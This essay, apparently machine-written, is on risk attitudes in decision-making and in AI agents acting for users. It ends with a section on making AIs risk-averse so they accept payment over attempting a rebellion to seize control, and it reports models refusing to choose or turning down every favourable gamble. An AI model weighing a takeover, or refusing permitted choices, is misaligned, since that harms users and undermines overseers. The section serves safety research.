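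Hardly anyone would want this, and the laboratory evidence does not imply that they do. Participants in those experiments valued small gains on top of what they already had, whereas Jones's curvature describes how the value of a whole life changes with total consumption. The two could differ greatly even for a consistent person. A learner that applied the laboratory figure to a decision about AI risk would make an enormous error, even if it had interpreted every answer correctly.

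Asking about large stakes directly would avoid this mistake but introduce another. Suppose a survey asks for the highest one-time risk of extinction a person would accept in exchange for 10% growth. Under expected utility, someone with a curvature of 2 would answer 4.9%. But the answer is a kind of probability equivalent, so probability weighting and loss aversion affect it as they affected the patient's answer about surgery. If this person has the 1992 parameters and regards growth as a gain and extinction as a loss, they would answer about 0.4%. Loss aversion alone would lower the answer to 2.2%, and weighting alone to about 1.3%.

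An analyst who assumed expected utility would infer from the answer of 0.4% that the person's curvature was about 6. An analyst who corrected the answer with the 1992 parameters would recover the curvature of 2, and could then recommend accepting a chance of extinction twelve times as high as the person said they would tolerate. As with the patient, this advice is right only if both distortions are mistakes, and the evidence on whether they are comes from lotteries with prizes of tens of dollars. Prelec's formula would also give a different answer from the one used here, because the relevant probabilities are below 1%.

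### A loss that everyone shares

Jones's models add up individual deaths, so in them a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify accepting less risk than his figures imply. A laboratory lottery can't measure this feeling, because its outcome affects only one person.

Spending on asteroid defence, by contrast, gives some evidence that people put little weight on unlikely disasters that would affect everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that US spending of about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans at risk, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of her benchmark of $7.5 million. Yet in a 2023 poll only 9% of Americans thought that NASA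 should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the individual deaths added together, or may be unable to judge whether spending on such a small probability is adequate. Countries also have a reason to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone. The low spending is therefore weak evidence about anybody's attitude to risk, and the calculation relies on rough guesses about how much the spending reduced the danger.

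Models of what society ought to spend give much larger figures. Jones's 2025 model assumes a curvature of 2 and a 1% chance of extinction from AI over a decade, and that spending could eliminate half of this risk. Without counting future generations, the best level of spending is then 15.8% of national income every year, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a risk that starts near zero and keeps rising. A planner deciding for everyone would give up almost all consumption to avoid it. A survey question that states only today's risk, or only a total for the century, would not capture this difference in timing.

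People who share a risk must also live with the same decision about it, even if they want different ones. In Jones's first model, with a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone with average consumption would want the AI to run for about four and a half years. If everyone has the same utility function, someone who consumes half the average would want it to run for about 11 years and would accept a total extinction risk of 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average would never start it. They all have the same attitude to risk, and their choices differ only because some have more to lose.

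## Delegating high-stakes decisions

Every choice an AI agent makes under uncertainty reflects some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose that attitude. When an agent invests someone's savings or helps arrange their medical care, its developer has to decide whether the attitude should come from the user, and how far the agent should trust what it has learned about them.

### Proxies and tools

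*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways of building an AI agent. The first is a proxy, which represents its user and should take the risks its user would take. The second is an off-the-shelf tool, which is meant to get good results, so its developer sets or at least limits its attitude to risk, and users choose between tools with known track records.

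In one example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting into the new restaurant, while the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate reserves a table at the mediocre one. A proxy would have to learn this difference, but a tool that maximised expected value would send both to the new restaurant.

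Which design is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet that happens to pay off. If the client was cautious only to end up with enough money, they have lost nothing. If they object to the gamble itself, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues connect the first view with tools and the second with proxies.

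Human professionals sometimes act as their client would and sometimes use their own judgment. A personal assistant who writes emails in a client's name should act much as the client would. But a doctor doesn't have to order every test that an anxious patient wants, and a financial adviser can refuse to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency. It can also be unclear which of a client's attitudes to follow. Someone who avoids every risky investment may also dread being poor in old age, and an adviser who avoids those investments for them may bring that about.

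Developers can also combine the two designs. For example, an agent could copy its user's attitude to risk but refuse to be reckless, or it could start with a standard attitude and adjust it slightly. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour giving developers a good deal of control, partly because developers share responsibility for the harm their agents cause, and partly because they doubt that anyone can measure a user's attitude well enough to build an accurate proxy.

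### Broad classes or precise measurements

Choices between hypothetical lotteries may not show how cautious people are when the stakes are real. In 2002, Holt and Laury found that people were about as cautious with large imaginary prizes as with small ones, but more cautious when the large prizes were real. An agent that learned from choices about imaginary prizes could therefore take too much risk with its user's real savings. In a later review, Holt and Laury reported that even the ranking of people by risk aversion depended on the method used to measure it.

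Clatterbuck and colleagues put more trust in what people actually do and in how they describe themselves in general. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and found the answers fairly reliable. Reports of smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation also predicted people's choices in experiments with real money. People's attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and finance correlated with one another at about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation.

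Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the 0-to-10 question and sorting users into five classes by their answers. For an international flight, an agent might get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour early. The agent could then learn from the user's behaviour and feedback, but it would not apply what it learned about flights to decisions about health.

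Laboratory evidence shows that many people treat likely and unlikely gains differently, which such classes leave out. Suppose the agent places the person from the earlier examples in a class with a power of 0.70 and no probability weighting. This class matches the person's price of about $37 for an even chance of $100. But the agent would value a 10% chance of $100 at about $4 and a 90% chance at about $86, while the person values them at $15 and $68.

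Self-descriptions aren't always better than lottery choices, either. In Ellis and Huang's real-money experiment, Claude predicted people's choices slightly better from 13 earlier choices than from their written instructions. The two findings are compatible, because lottery choices may predict other lottery choices well but predict poorly how someone drives or invests. At a correlation of 0.5, risk attitudes in one area account for only a quarter of the variation in another.

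Real behaviour has a weakness of its own, since someone who always arrives early at the airport may simply overestimate the queues.

A sensible compromise is to use broad classes for everyday decisions and measure more precisely when the stakes are high and the odds are known, as with an annuity or an operation. Classes also limit how badly an agent can misjudge someone. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three portfolios by the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

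| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Growth of $10,000 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

If the agent had wrongly placed a bold client in the conservative portfolio, the client would have ended up with less than half as much money as in the aggressive one. A cautious client wrongly placed in the aggressive portfolio would have endured a loss of 44.4%. These are serious errors, but no client could have had everything in stocks, and each could have seen from the table roughly what to expect.

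### One decision or a million

A developer who sets an agent's attitude to risk sets it for everyone who uses the agent. Thoma describes the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. It is often unclear whether an artificial agent acts for its individual user or for the developer or regulator who controls many such agents, and the two may have good reason to want different attitudes to risk.

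In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. She then considers someone who has to decide a hundred such cases in advance. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and almost certainly more than 100, so always choosing the first now looks unreasonable.

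How quickly repetition makes caution look wrong depends on how much better the gamble is on average. Thoma also considers a version of the single decision in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%, or 1.02 lives on average. The table shows the chance that always gambling would save fewer people than always playing safe:

| Number of decisions | 50% chance of saving three | 34% chance of saving three |
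|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 8% |

A developer therefore can't justify ignoring risk just by saying that the software will make many decisions. With the 34% chance, even 10,000 decisions leave a real possibility of a worse total.

These figures also depend on the decisions being independent, as Thoma's do. If one agent invests in the same way for a million people, a market crash will hit all of them together. Combining their investments then does little to reduce the risk, so the developer has as much reason for caution as any single client.

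It also matters who receives the gains. Suppose a million users each hold a ticket with a 90% chance of $100, and a dealer offers $75 for each. An agent that kept all the tickets would raise the users' combined payout from $75 million to about $90 million, but about 100,000 users would get nothing. If the developer pooled the tickets, everyone could receive about $90, which even the most cautious user would prefer to $75. Without pooling, each user still faces the same gamble, and the larger total gives a cautious user no reason to accept it.

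In the rescue case, by contrast, gambling improves the prospects of the people at risk. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of rescue if the centre plays safe and a 37.5% chance if it gambles. The argument for ignoring risk is therefore much stronger for rescue services than for personal savings.

Thoma finds serious problems with both approaches. If rescue software follows the caution of individual users, more people will almost certainly die overall. If it follows the developer's view, users may have to accept choices they would never have made, and companies or governments will control decisions they used to leave to individuals. She suggests that agents acting for individuals could have adjustable risk settings. When nobody knows the user's attitude to risk, she finds it attractive to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a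 principle Buchak has defended.

That default suits some decisions better than others. Thoma mentions a robot nurse that must decide whether a symptom justifies calling a human. Calling at the slightest sign may be the cautious choice for one patient, but if the robots at every bed do this, they will draw nurses away from patients who need them more.

### How cautious agents already are

An agent that has little information about its user falls back on its own attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) measured this attitude by offering language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. The person in the earlier examples would value it at about 7.5 tokens, so GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models,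 would have represented them best if none of the models had any information about them.

Many of the newer models seem to choose by calculating the average payoff. This makes them consistent, but what is at stake, including legal constraints, has surprisingly little effect on their choices. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, but less stable. The sure amount it treated as equal to the gamble moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that models are moving towards either ignoring risk or avoiding it too much.

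They used only even chances, so their results can't show whether a model overweights small probabilities. They also didn't try to separate the model's attitude to risk from how much it values additional tokens. A developer would need to test a model at other odds before using it to choose insurance, for example.

Training a model to be safe may also make it more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and prompts did not remove the added caution. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) likewise found that further training changed a model's attitude to risk more effectively than prompting. Telling an agent to take more risks may therefore do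 little to help a bold user.

Evidence from financial advice also suggests that risk-taking users are harder to serve. Takayanagi and colleagues ran role-played interviews in which a small language model understood the conservative investor far better than the risk-taking one. Larger models should do better, but complex decisions may remain a problem. Liu and colleagues tested models on descriptions of invented people and found that the models made reasonable choices for them in simple problems but did worse in more complex ones.

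An unconscious patient cannot correct an agent that has misjudged how much risk they would accept, whereas a client of an investment service can complain or leave. If the agent's choice kills the patient, nobody will find out whether the patient would have agreed to it.

### Four policies for an uncertain attitude

An agent that has estimated its user's attitude to risk can copy the user's choices, correct them for distortion, ask the user to reconsider them, or act only when all plausible interpretations of that attitude favor the same action. The first three options roughly match three kinds of preference that Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish: revealed preferences, which explain what people do; deep preferences, which reflect their underlying values; and stated preferences, which people report.

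Suppose a user owns shares that have an even chance of being worth $100,000 or nothing, and a buyer offers $40,000 for them. The agent has learned the user's attitude to risk only from even-chance gambles on this scale. It models the user with the power of 0.88 and the weighting curve from the earlier examples, so it would accept any offer above $37,400. Without probability weighting, it would accept only offers above $45,500.

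The agent is wrong about why the user is cautious. This user is cautious because their utility function has an exponent of 0.70, and they don't distort probabilities at all. The mistake doesn't show up in even-chance gambles, since the lowest price the user would accept is still $37,400.

An agent that copies the user will sell the shares, which is what the user wants. Errors in the agent's model of the user do little harm as long as new decisions resemble old ones. But suppose the shares instead had a 90% chance of being worth $100,000. The agent would estimate that the user valued them at $67,900, when the user actually values them at $86,100, so it would sell them for $75,000. Copying also preserves any false beliefs behind the user's earlier choices.

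Correction fails even with the original shares. The agent correctly predicts that the user would sell for $40,000, but treats part of this caution as a mistake and keeps the shares. This exposes the user to a 50% chance of getting nothing, all to remove a distortion the user doesn't have. The medical correction described earlier could fail in the same way, except that the user would be risking death instead of $40,000. Developers should therefore require stronger evidence for correction than for the other policies, including evidence that the distortion is an error and not part of what the user wants.

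If the agent asks, the user can reject its diagnosis. The agent might say that keeping the shares is worth $10,000 more on average but carries an even chance of losing everything, and ask whether the user still wants to sell. But the question could change the answer. A user who hears only about the extra $10,000 may keep the shares even though nothing was wrong with their original choice. The agent could reduce this danger by describing the choice in more than one way and checking that the answer stays the same.

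Asking also takes time, and the people who most need protection may be unable to answer. Patients can say in advance how much risk they would accept in an operation, but their view may change once they are ill.

An agent that acts only where the readings agree will sell for more than $45,500, refuse less than $37,400, and leave any offer in between to the user. It therefore avoids the mistake that correction makes with the $40,000 offer. But it can still make a mistake if its list omits the correct reading. If the user is bold and values the shares at $55,000, an offer of $47,000 will look acceptable on both readings, and the agent will sell too cheaply. A longer list reduces this risk but leaves more decisions to the user.

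Delaying a decision can also settle it. If the buyer's offer expires, the user keeps the shares. If an unconscious patient's preferences could plausibly favor or oppose an operation and the hospital waits, it has in effect refused the operation. A developer who chooses this policy still has to decide what the agent should do when nobody answers in time.

For large decisions that can wait, the best approach seems to be for the agent to ask the user unless all plausible readings of the user's past choices favor the same action. Copying the user's risk-taking, including any distortions, is reasonable for small, reversible decisions like those the agent has already observed. Correcting for those distortions is hardest to justify when the user can be asked.

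### Risk-averse AI as a safeguard

So far, the agent's attitude to risk has mattered because it affects how well the agent serves the user. Some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse for a different reason, to protect people from systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make this case in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), focusing on an AI's attitude to resources it controls, such as money and computing power.

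Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion against humans has a 50% chance of giving it control of the universe. If it cares only about its average resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AIs to behave roughly as if they had the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−α·w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility can never exceed 1, so a successful rebellion is worth about 1 and a 50% chance of success about 0.5. With α at 0.01, a 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth slightly more than that. The AI would cooperate for $394 even if it thought there was a 49% chance that humans would break their promise. An AI that was much more risk-averse might be dangerous in another way, because it might steal $10 when it was almost certain to succeed.

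The safeguard works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling, so it may fail with extremely powerful systems. Thornley and MacAskill see it as an extra line of defence, useful mainly with earlier systems that are less confident that they could rebel successfully.

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over, so the caution it learns from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model on gambles of up to $100 and then offered it imaginary prizes of astronomical size. Training on worked examples raised the rate at which it chose the safe, cooperative option from about 2% to about 70%. Two other methods produced rates of 52% and 39%. The improvement is large, but Zhang and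 colleagues acknowledge that a model that still takes the dangerous option in nearly a third of cases is not a reliable safeguard.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to match a written description of a cautious character, without showing them the kind of numerical question used in the test. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules for particular situations. The training worked well on two of the models, both from Google's Gemma family, and less well on the other two. The largest Gemma model became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also showed a stronger preference for short-term rewards.

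This caution could hurt a bold user if the AI applied it to the user's resources as well as its own. With α at 0.01, an AI that treated the user's savings as its own would give up an even chance of $100,000 for about $70. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, the trained caution carried over to money for another user, though less strongly than to the AI's own computing time. A safety researcher might welcome this as a sign that the caution is general, even though it would serve a bold user badly.

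The conflict is avoidable, because an AI that is cautious with its own money can still take risks with someone else's. Thornley and MacAskill suggest designing the AI's pay to encourage this, much as hedge funds use bonuses to encourage cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money. A fixed share of the user's gains would not be enough. If the AI received 0.1%, a 50% chance of $100,000 for the user would be a 50% chance of $100 for the AI, which it values at about $38. It would therefore sell the user's gamble for anything above about $38,000.

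The AI's pay would have to rise faster than the user's wealth. For example, the developer could pay the AI nothing if the user ends up with nothing, $28.77 if the user gets $50,000, and $69.31 if the user gets $100,000. The AI would then be indifferent between $50,000 for certain and an even chance of $100,000 for the user, as a risk-neutral user would be. For a bolder user who values the gamble at $60,000, the developer would have to pay the $28.77 when the user gets $60,000, not $50,000. To set the right payments, the developer would already have to know the user's attitude to risk.
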